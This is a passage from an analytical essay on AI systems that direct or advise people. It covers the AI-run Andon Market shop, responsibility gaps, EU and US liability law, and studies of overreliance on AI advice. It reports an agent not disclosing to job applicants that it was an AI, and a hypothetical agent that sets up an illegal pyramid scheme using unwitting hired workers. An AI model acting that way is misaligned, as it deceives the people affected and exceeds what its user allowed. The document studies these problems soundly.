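Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, is a more complete case of an AI system that divides work among people, and nobody hides who is in charge. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a payment card and instructions to make a profit. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened in April 2026. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by December a screen in the shop displayed the name of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

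Luna can order stock and send emails without help, so it is not purely an adviser, but it can't put anything on a shelf, open the door or watch for shoplifters. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Luna advertised for staff, interviewed them by phone and hired two full-time workers. Other reports count three workers, and the third may be a part-timer quoted in Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai*. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the staff greet customers and restock the shelves, while Luna handles prices, stock and suppliers.

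Early on, Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put them on sale as merchandise. It also kept buying candles. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Luna muddled the staff rota so badly that the shop closed for three days, and that the business lost $13,000 within about two weeks of opening. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that it picked a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront. By September, $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left.

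These errors were easy to notice. Anybody in the shop could see a pile of seat covers, for example, so d was close to 1. Andon Market is therefore a poor test of whether people would notice a plan whose purpose was hidden, but a better test of what they do once they have noticed something.

Workers sometimes ignore an AI's instructions. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an interview in which a clerk said that he sometimes ignores requests from Luna, the store's AI, to check the back room, because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly misidentified an electrical cover in photographs of the floor as a stray coaster and instructed him to pick it up. The clerk said it was almost as if he were running the store and the AI had a checklist.

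Andon Labs put an AI agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, and the staff argued back. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. They later filled a shelf with Mona's strangest purchases and called it the "Hall of Shame", according to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Speaking up was easy for them because the mistake was funny and nobody was likely to lose a job over it. It is harder for a worker who suspects something serious but has less evidence.

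Noticing a problem is also of little use to a worker who has no authority to fix it. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty knew what they wanted and could have handed it over, but no one had authorised the employee to take cash, a card or an online payment. The visitors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken, The Next Web reports.

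An AI that directs several people may not keep track of the whole plan itself. Luna wrote a staff handbook that included an attendance policy, then lost track of it. When one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna spent months giving warnings and arranging extra training but took no action under its own policy. Andon Labs then told it to search its memory for its rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

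Barmann (2026) wrote in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that it felt as if Luna "was led to this decision" by the people behind the project. That is more accurate than the August headlines that called this the first time an AI had fired a human. Luna had been asked to look up the lateness rules and then reconsider a late employee, which left little doubt about the likely answer. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, had told Fortune in June that AI agents were running businesses without a single human decision-maker, but that was not true of this decision, at least.

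Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay and full legal protection. The company says that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and Petersson said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Under this arrangement, someone other than Luna looked at the dismissal before it happened. The Star reports that one worker earned $24 an hour and the other two, both women, earned $22, all without health benefits, and that Luna attributed the difference in pay to experience.

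These protections depend on an employer whose business is to watch Luna closely. An ordinary shop would buy an AI manager partly to save on supervision. Luna also did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, on the grounds that this "would confuse candidates". Workers who do not know who gives their orders are less likely to know where to complain about them.

### When dividing the work makes it safer

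Most divided work is harmless, and people could not run a hospital or build a bridge without it. The person who pours the concrete does not need to understand the traffic forecast. Nearly all employees work without knowing the whole plan, so not knowing it is a poor warning sign.

Organisations also divide work to prevent fraud, a practice called separation of duties. David Clark and David Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) describes how this works for purchases. Different employees approve the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment. An employee can't pay a fake supplier alone, because the invoice would have no matching order or delivery. If each employee independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that two particular employees are both dishonest is 0.25%. Clark and Wilson note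 that the method fails if employees collude.

Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, lost more than £800 million. Leeson ran both the trading and the office that settled the trades, so he could hide his losses from the people who might have stopped him. If somebody else had kept the records, they would have had a good chance of noticing the losses within weeks, without knowing anything about Leeson's strategy.

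Separation of duties divides the power to act and gives each person something to check. The employee who authorises a payment sees only the part of the purchase where a fraud would show up, and is expected to refuse a payment without a matching order. In the formula's terms, the accountants have made d high by how they divide the work, and s high by making it normal to object. For the worker who phones to ask about opening hours, the task was not chosen to expose wrongdoing, and objecting is not a normal part of the job.

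Having several people approve a purchase offers less protection if the same AI system advises all of them. Suppose it summarises the order for one employee, the delivery for another and the invoice for a third. If the system has misread the supplier's name, all three may sign off on the same mistake. To make their checks independent again, they would have to open the original documents, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did when their scores were wrong.

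Sometimes a plan works better if the people carrying it out don't know all of it. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the nurses know who gets the drug and who gets a placebo, because their hopes could distort the results. But a nurse who sees one patient get worse can't tell whether the drug is to blame. Large trials therefore often have an independent committee that sees the results for both groups and can recommend stopping early, so the nurses can safely work without that information. The committee's role is close to that of a plan owner, the named person who sees a whole plan and can stop it.

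## Who is responsible when advice is followed

Someone harmed by a decision may want an explanation, compensation or the punishment of those responsible. If a person made the decision on an AI system's advice, different people or organizations may have to meet these demands. After a wrong diagnosis, for example, a doctor might explain what happened while a hospital or a software company pays compensation.

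### Too many people to blame

Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The usual responses are to blame whoever is in charge or to blame everyone together. Thompson preferred to judge each person by whether they helped cause the outcome, acted freely, and knew what they were doing.

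Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) gives reasons to reject the excuses an official might offer for approving whatever the software recommends. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in an office where staff are interchangeable, but if it excused one official it would excuse all of them, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is also a weak excuse for someone who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A manager who gives staff one minute per case can be responsible for a mistake without foreseeing which case will go wrong.

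Even if everyone at fault gets a fair share of the blame, the shares may add up to less than the harm warrants. Suppose a clerk mistypes a date, an engineer skips a test and a caseworker accepts one recommendation too quickly, and so the government deports someone who had a right to stay. Each lapse is ordinary, and none is as bad as the deportation.

### Harm without a mistake

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a machine that learns can cause harm without anyone having made a mistake. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts. An ordinary machine has a manual describing what it will do. The operator is responsible if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. But a learning machine changes its behaviour in ways that neither the operator nor the manufacturer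 can predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is responsible under traditional ideas of responsibility.

One of Matthias's examples is an advisory system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. A healthy patient could suffer badly from a false diagnosis even though the designers had made a sensible choice. A pathologist could check every result, but he pointed out that hospitals would want the system precisely where they had no pathologist.

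The responsibility gap is narrower for most of today's advisory systems. They usually have a human intermediary, and many stop learning at release, so the developer can test the version that people will use. But one problem remains, because Matthias also argued that a person cannot really supervise a machine that has information they lack. For example, a caseworker who sees a risk score but none of the data behind it has the final say but little control.

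Philosophers disagree about how much the responsibility gap matters. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts fatalists, who think nobody can close it, with deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle it. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are welcome, because leaving certain tragic choices to a machine can spare people a heavy burden. That argument may hold when two patients need the last intensive-care bed, but not when someone loses a loan because of a data error. A machine that only advises also relieves little of the burden, because the doctor still has to choose.

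### Blaming the nearest person

After an accident, the public and the press tend to blame someone even if nobody had much control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged equipment that started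 the accident, but had chosen not to shut the reactor down to fix it.

The operators did make the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it. She objects that the blame stopped with them, when other people had designed the control room and decided how to run the plant. The law can also leave the blame with the operator. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that in the United States, pilots are legally responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it.

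It can be hard to tell a scapegoat from someone who was careless. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Crash investigators criticised Uber's safety culture but also found that the driver had been looking at a phone. It seems fairest to judge an intermediary who follows bad advice by what they could see, how long they had to act and whether they could have refused. It would be reasonable to blame an Allegheny County hotline worker who never opened the original records they had access to, but not someone hired online to photograph a building.

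### Assigning duties in advance

Thompson proposes deciding who will answer for a failure before it happens. An organisation appoints overseers to monitor how it works and make or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, people know whom to blame for a disaster, even if many others contributed to it. Thompson acknowledges the irony that this involves even more people. Overseers also need independence and inside knowledge, but the people who know an organisation best are often friends with the colleagues they would have to criticise.

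*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It models a joint decision as a game in which people move in turn, and proves that no responsibility gap can arise when there are only two players. With more players, a gap often means that managers did not assign tasks in an accountable way. If they could not do this, the fault lies with the leaders who defined the managers' roles badly. The gap therefore disappears at a high enough level of the hierarchy, but real organisations are less orderly than games, and finding the responsible executive does not compensate anyone.

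In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) consider responsibility for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to approve each step. They imagine a researcher whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The researcher decides in advance what the agent's goals and limits are and when it must ask for help, then inspects what it did and revises the rules. If the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, the researcher's responsibility depends on whether the rules and inspections protected confidential work as well as the researcher's role required, not on whether the researcher could have foreseen that particular email.

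One argument starts from the duties that come with a role, such as a driver's duty to guard against collisions. Someone who puts an agent to work has a similar duty, and fulfils it by writing, checking and revising the agent's rules. So when harm occurs, someone always had a duty beforehand. If a system is impossible to oversee properly, the duty is to delay deploying it.

The argument relies on a weaker kind of responsibility than blame. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, holds that a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. A careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation. By this standard, AI makes too many people responsible. In one of Kiener's examples, a self-driving car crashes because its software speeds up during a brief gap in fog and its owner has fitted tyres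 with less grip. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so both the engineer and the owner must answer for it.

This does close the gap in one sense, but a victim could receive many sincere explanations and still get no compensation. It also works only if the people with duties can carry them out, and Baum and colleagues agree that performing them as a formality is not enough. If an employer names a junior clerk to oversee a system the clerk cannot understand, it has only chosen in advance who will take the blame when the system fails.

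### When a recommendation is legally the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing". It covers decisions, such as refusing a loan, that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply, with safeguards, when a contract requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it. An organisation might hope to avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

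In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which would not fully explain how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA said that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low.

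The judges wanted to prevent a legal version of the responsibility gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made. In a 2025 case involving the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data.

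Under the SCHUFA ruling, the legal status of advice depends partly on how people use it. The same low score could be a decision at a bank that refuses 98% of applicants who have it and only advice at a bank that refuses 50%. The court set no percentage, and a percentage alone would be poor evidence, since staff who examined every file carefully might still agree with an accurate score 98% of the time. How often they reject the score when it is wrong would be more informative.

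Regulators and courts also look at what the human did. European data-protection authorities say that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes "meaningful human involvement" an explicit test, though it also permits more automated decisions than the EU does. An official who accepts every recommendation with a click would probably fail that test. But the rules might still not cover a tool like the Home Office's IPIC, because a court could decide that choosing which case to look at next does not affect anyone significantly enough.

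### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act goes further and specifies what human oversight requires. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit, policing and immigration. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
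- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also tell people when a high-risk system in one of the listed uses helps to make decisions about them, though separate rules apply to law enforcement. Telling people would reduce the secrecy described earlier, where they cannot correct errors because they don't know that software was involved.

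These duties do not apply yet. Most of them were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The requirement for authority and support is the most useful part, because it makes the employer responsible for whether an overseer can do the job. The requirement to be aware of automation bias is weaker, since flawed advice lowered doctors' scores in Qazi and colleagues' trial even though they had learned how to evaluate a model's output. The Act requires more only when remote biometric systems are used to identify people. Two qualified people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police and border authorities.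 The two may still make the same mistake if they look at the same misleading image.

Article 14(3) of the Act requires oversight to be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but the Act does not specify exactly how much is enough. Baum and colleagues conclude that the legality of using a system nobody can oversee properly has to be settled case by case.

### When advice counts as a medical device

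American law draws the line differently. Congress decided in 2016 that some software for health professionals is not a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, reissued in January 2026, explains which. Besides meeting the two conditions about the professional's judgement, the software must work with ordinary medical information and must not analyse medical images or signals. Software that analyses mammograms is therefore a device, even if it gives clear reasons for its results. Software that advises patients directly is not exempt either.

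The FDA expects developers to give professionals enough information to review a recommendation independently. The developer should say which patients the software is for and what information it uses, and describe in plain language its logic, the data behind it and how well it performed in testing. The software should also point out anything missing or unusual in the particular patient's record. The new version is more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for that reason alone, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

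The review condition concerns only what a clinician could do, so a program can pass with a clear explanation that nobody reads. If it passes, the FDA does not review its accuracy before hospitals start using it, so the clinician becomes one of the main protections against its errors. The Kenyan trial gives some reason for concern, since the review panel judged that 72% of clinicians' responses to the red alerts were not clinically justified.

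### Malpractice in both directions

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have given, and that this caused an injury. Whether the doctor followed or rejected an AI system's advice doesn't by itself determine whether the care met that standard. A doctor can be negligent for prescribing a dangerous dose because the software suggested it, or for dismissing a correct warning without looking at the patient. As more hospitals adopt these systems, patients may also argue that a competent doctor would have consulted one.

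Few such cases have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose choice of treatment harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce blame.

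In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told 1,334 adults about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer and whose patient was harmed. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
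|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI had found the problem, the share siding with the patient was 13 to 17 percentage points higher than when there was no AI. When the AI had missed it too, the share was only slightly lower than with no AI, and the difference could easily be due to chance. An AI second opinion seems to offer little protection to a radiologist who misses something the AI also missed, and to add considerable risk if the AI found it.

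This gives radiologists a reason to act on every alert, including those they believe are false, which would lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies for patients. In the brain-bleed case, when the AI had found the bleed, telling participants that half of its alarms were false lowered the share who sided with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. The effect in the cancer case was smaller and not statistically significant. Lawyers defending a radiologist would have good reason to show jurors the AI's error rates, though those rates would have to come from the hospital's own patients to be convincing.

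Real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, so these percentages do not predict verdicts. Participants also knew that the radiologist had been wrong, and hindsight makes an ignored alert look obviously correct, even if the radiologist had correctly ignored fifty others that week.

### The innocent agent

Criminal law has long dealt with people who carry out someone else's plan without knowing what it is. In *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century English case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The wife did not know the apple was poisoned and was not guilty of murder, but her husband was. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent, and the law treats whoever used the agent as if they had committed the crime directly.

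Joshua Krook argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that this doctrine fails when software takes the husband's place. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to register a company and organise meetings. The workers do not know the scheme is illegal, the user never wanted a crime, and the developer neither intended nor foresaw one. The doctrine would pass guilt from the workers to whoever was using them, but here that is a program, which the law cannot convict.

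Krook analyses five scenarios, each with a user, an AI agent, a developer and a hired worker. Of the 20 combinations of party and scenario, he counts one where the party is clearly liable, ten where liability depends on things like knowledge or negligence, and nine where the party is not liable. Five of those nine are the AI agent, which cannot be liable in any scenario. The nine are not a count of unpunished crimes, since another party may be liable in the same scenario. When a user deliberately has an agent commit a crime, the user is guilty and the ordinary doctrine works well.

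A smaller but still troubling gap remains when the workers suspect nothing and either the agent commits a crime its user did not want or nobody can identify the user. Even then, someone may become guilty later. For example, a user who discovered the pyramid scheme and kept collecting the money could no longer claim ignorance.

Ignorance protects workers only if it is genuine. In English law, someone who helps with a crime must know the essential facts that make it one, but deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowing. This rule is sensible when a worker is asked to move a suspicious amount of money through a personal account, but it is harder to apply when each errand looks innocent. Krook also warns that if the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can find, which would give the police a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. This would be an especially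 harsh case of a moral crumple zone.

### Liability without fault

One way to fill these gaps is strict liability, which makes someone liable for a harm even if they did not intend it and were not careless. Krook proposes it for developers whose agents cause large-scale harm to society, much as it already applies to some chemical pollution. He also proposes it for users and hired workers, for risks that have become common knowledge. Another of his models is the law on dangerous animals, which can make a keeper liable for what an escaped animal does.

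Krook raises some of the objections himself. Developers still cannot reliably stop users from getting around their safeguards, despite years of trying, so a strict offence might punish them for something they were trying to prevent. The comparison with animals is also imperfect, because the user of an agent that had never misbehaved would have no warning that it was dangerous. He also argues that punishing the AI system itself would achieve little, since a user could open a new account and start again.

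Extending strict liability to hired workers seems a mistake. It would encourage them to be careful, but no amount of care would let them discover a harmful plan from an errand that looks innocent. They are also the least able to pay. Developers and the companies that use their systems can test the software, buy insurance and spread the cost over many customers. The case for holding these businesses liable without proof of fault is therefore much stronger, especially for compensation rather than criminal punishment, which usually implies wrongdoing.

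The EU is adopting something close to this for compensation. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People injured by defective software won't have to prove that the developer was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology is too complex for them to prove one. They still have to show that the product was defective, which is difficult for advice. A system that is right 98% of the time will give 200 wrong recommendations in 10,000 cases, and each could be an expected error in a product that works as well as anyone could reasonably demand.

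It is also unclear whether bad advice counts as a defective product. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column gave the treatment time as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed it had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that, under the older directive, the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chat assistant is software, which the new directive covers, but its answers can look much like a newspaper column. Courts will have to decide whether to treat a wrong answer as a software defect or like the wrong advice in the column.

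An intermediary can also protect the developer. Under an American rule called the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can usually fulfil its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. The rule makes sense when the doctor understands the warning and can act on it. If courts applied it to an AI system whose errors doctors had no practical way to detect, a one-sentence warning in the manual could shift most of the responsibility from the developer to the doctor, who was least able to prevent the harm.

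Some cases need no new law. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. When he sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate him, because a company is responsible for the information on its own website. The case was easy to decide because the customer could identify and sue the company behind the chatbot. If the adviser is an openly available model run by someone anonymous, the victim has a valid claim under strict liability but nobody to sue. Matthias noted that society already spreads the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault through taxes and insurance, and a public compensation fund may be the only realistic source of money for such victims.

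## Helping one person judge a recommendation

Compensation comes only after bad advice has caused harm, so hospitals and other employers would rather help the intermediary reject it. Designers have tried making people decide before seeing the advice, delaying the advice, explaining it, colour-coding it and sometimes hiding it. Many of these methods lead people to reject more wrong advice, but often more right advice too.

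### Counting both kinds of mistake

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects. They had 400 online workers answer two difficult logic questions from the American law-school admission test, see advice from GPT-4o and answer again. They randomized whether the advice was right and which of four versions each worker saw. The table covers only cases where the worker's first answer differed from the advice.

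| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer with reasons | 66% | 44% |
| The same, with a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| The same, with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Reasons only, without stating the answer | 58% | 63% |

Anyone who looked only at the last column would choose to leave out the answer. Whether that is wise depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose a change in design makes people reject an extra share r of the wrong advice, but also an extra share k of the right advice. If a is the share of advice that is right, the pair-accuracy formula given earlier implies that a yes/no decision becomes more accurate only if:

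(1 − a) × r > a × k

Highlighting gained 18 points when the advice was wrong and lost 14 when it was right, so it would help overall only if the advice were right less than 56% of the time. Leaving out the answer gained 19 points and lost 8, which raises that limit to 70%. The reminder gained on both wrong and right advice, although its 5-point gain on right advice could easily be due to chance. With five possible answers, as in this test, the limits are lower, because someone who rejects wrong advice may keep a wrong answer of their own.

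These rates describe disagreements, so a must also refer to disagreements. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, a system with 90% accuracy is right in 69% of disagreements, and a system with 98% accuracy is right in 92%. Leaving out the answer would barely be worthwhile with the 90% system. With the 98% system, it would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did more than about five times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That could be true of a missed infection, but probably not of a wrong box size in a warehouse.

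The reminder is the easiest of these methods to add, but it did not clearly help when the same workers estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Bo and colleagues also point out that people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, that interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three on 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some workers saw the suggestion immediately, while others saw it only after deciding for themselves, waiting 30 seconds or clicking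 a button.

| Right ingredient picked | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps recovered nearly half of the accuracy that workers had lost to wrong advice, but they made almost no difference to accuracy overall. The figures imply that when the AI was right, workers picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing step. Because right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, this small loss offset most of the large gain on wrong suggestions.

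Buçinca and colleagues found no clear differences between the three steps. People caught more of the AI's errors with the designs they liked less and trusted less, which is a problem for companies that rely on user satisfaction to sell software. The steps were also more helpful to people who enjoy demanding mental work.

Letting people ask for advice is the gentlest of these steps. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 80 people judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with advice that was right 92.5% of the time. When advice was optional, people asked for it on about 27% of the pairs and were about as accurate overall as when they always saw it. They did slightly worse on pairs where the AI was right, and the results were too uncertain to establish whether they did better where it was wrong. They also followed advice more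 when they had asked for it, as Giacchetta and colleagues found with fraudulent emails, so people who ask for advice don't necessarily scrutinize it.

### Who should go first

Two 2026 trials with medical staff give less support than one might expect to the idea that deciding before seeing the advice protects people from anchoring on it.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group read the AI's analysis before writing their own. The other group first answered with ordinary resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. Doctors averaged 75% with ordinary resources alone, 82% when they saw the AI's analysis after answering, and 85% when they saw it first. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis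 and next steps, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the AI's analysis first. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis* also reports large gains in a 2026 comparison, both when doctors consulted an AI during their own diagnosis and when they consulted it afterward.

Doctors who decided first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI then tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses, which was supposed to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first and 3% of the time when the AI had. An AI that repeats the doctor's answer is of little use for catching errors. The obvious remedy is to have the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and to show the doctor its analysis only after the doctor has answered.

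The AI in that trial was good, averaging 87% on its own. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI fails. The researchers asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Participants learned that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the researchers then lowered its accuracy from 90% to 60%, 50% and zero.

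In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so participants were right exactly as often as they rejected the advice. Those who saw the advice first rejected 65% of it, and those who decided first rejected 52%. The second group's initial answers were still about as accurate as before, so they often switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Deciding first therefore protects people only if they keep their right answers when the AI disagrees. This group's confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI.

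Only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly. The final block should have made the failure easier to spot, because the sound and the picture came from different recordings. This was a laboratory task without a patient in the room, and real failures are usually less complete. Still, the results give little support for relying on a doctor to notice that a trusted system has broken. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that deciding first may also keep diagnostic skills in practice.

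### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Many people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. An explanation should help them spot a wrong answer, because the reasons given for it should be bad, but only if they read those reasons critically. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People were also more confident in their final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

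Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the likely benefit. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, accepting the answer is easier. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

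In small and medium mazes, showing people a highlighted path made no clear difference to how often they accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, people shown the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Solving such a maze unaided is slow, but following a coloured line until it hits a wall is quick. Later studies varied the form of the explanation, and people caught more errors when it was easier to check, for instance when the path changed colour after crossing a wall. A written list of moves ("left, up, right") contains the same information as a highlighted path but is harder to check, because the reader has to trace each move on the maze.

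People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more, but in Beck and colleagues' study, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect. Paying for each correct answer may be a better incentive than offering a bonus that most people don't expect to win.

Mazes are an ideal case because a person can check a suggested route by glancing at the walls. A fluent paragraph arguing for a wrong diagnosis offers no such easy check. Advisory systems should therefore make their recommendations easier to check by pointing to whatever would settle the matter, as the alert that prompted Vyonne Njeri to listen to a baby's heart did.

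Links to sources can work in a similar way. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, clickable sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones, which is better than most methods achieve. The benefit depends on people opening the links and on the linked pages being relevant, but earlier studies found that users seldom clicked and that AI search tools often cited pages that did not support their statements. A link to the exact line of a patient's record would probably help more than a link to a long guideline.

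People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Software could look for such contradictions and mark them.

### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence cue saves people time by showing them where to check, but it has to track actual errors. The highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A word can have a low probability only because a true statement could be phrased in many ways, and a false statement can consist entirely of high-probability words. Percentages have not worked much better. Kokje and colleagues review three face-matching studies that showed people a similarity score, either alongside the AI's verdict or instead of it, and none of the scores reduced reliance on wrong advice.

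Designers could instead state the model's overall accuracy, or give each recommendation a traffic-light rating based on whether other models agree with it. An accuracy statement is the same for every case, so it can make doctors more cautious in general but can't help them decide which recommendation to doubt. A traffic-light rating can help them decide this, and they can read it in a second.

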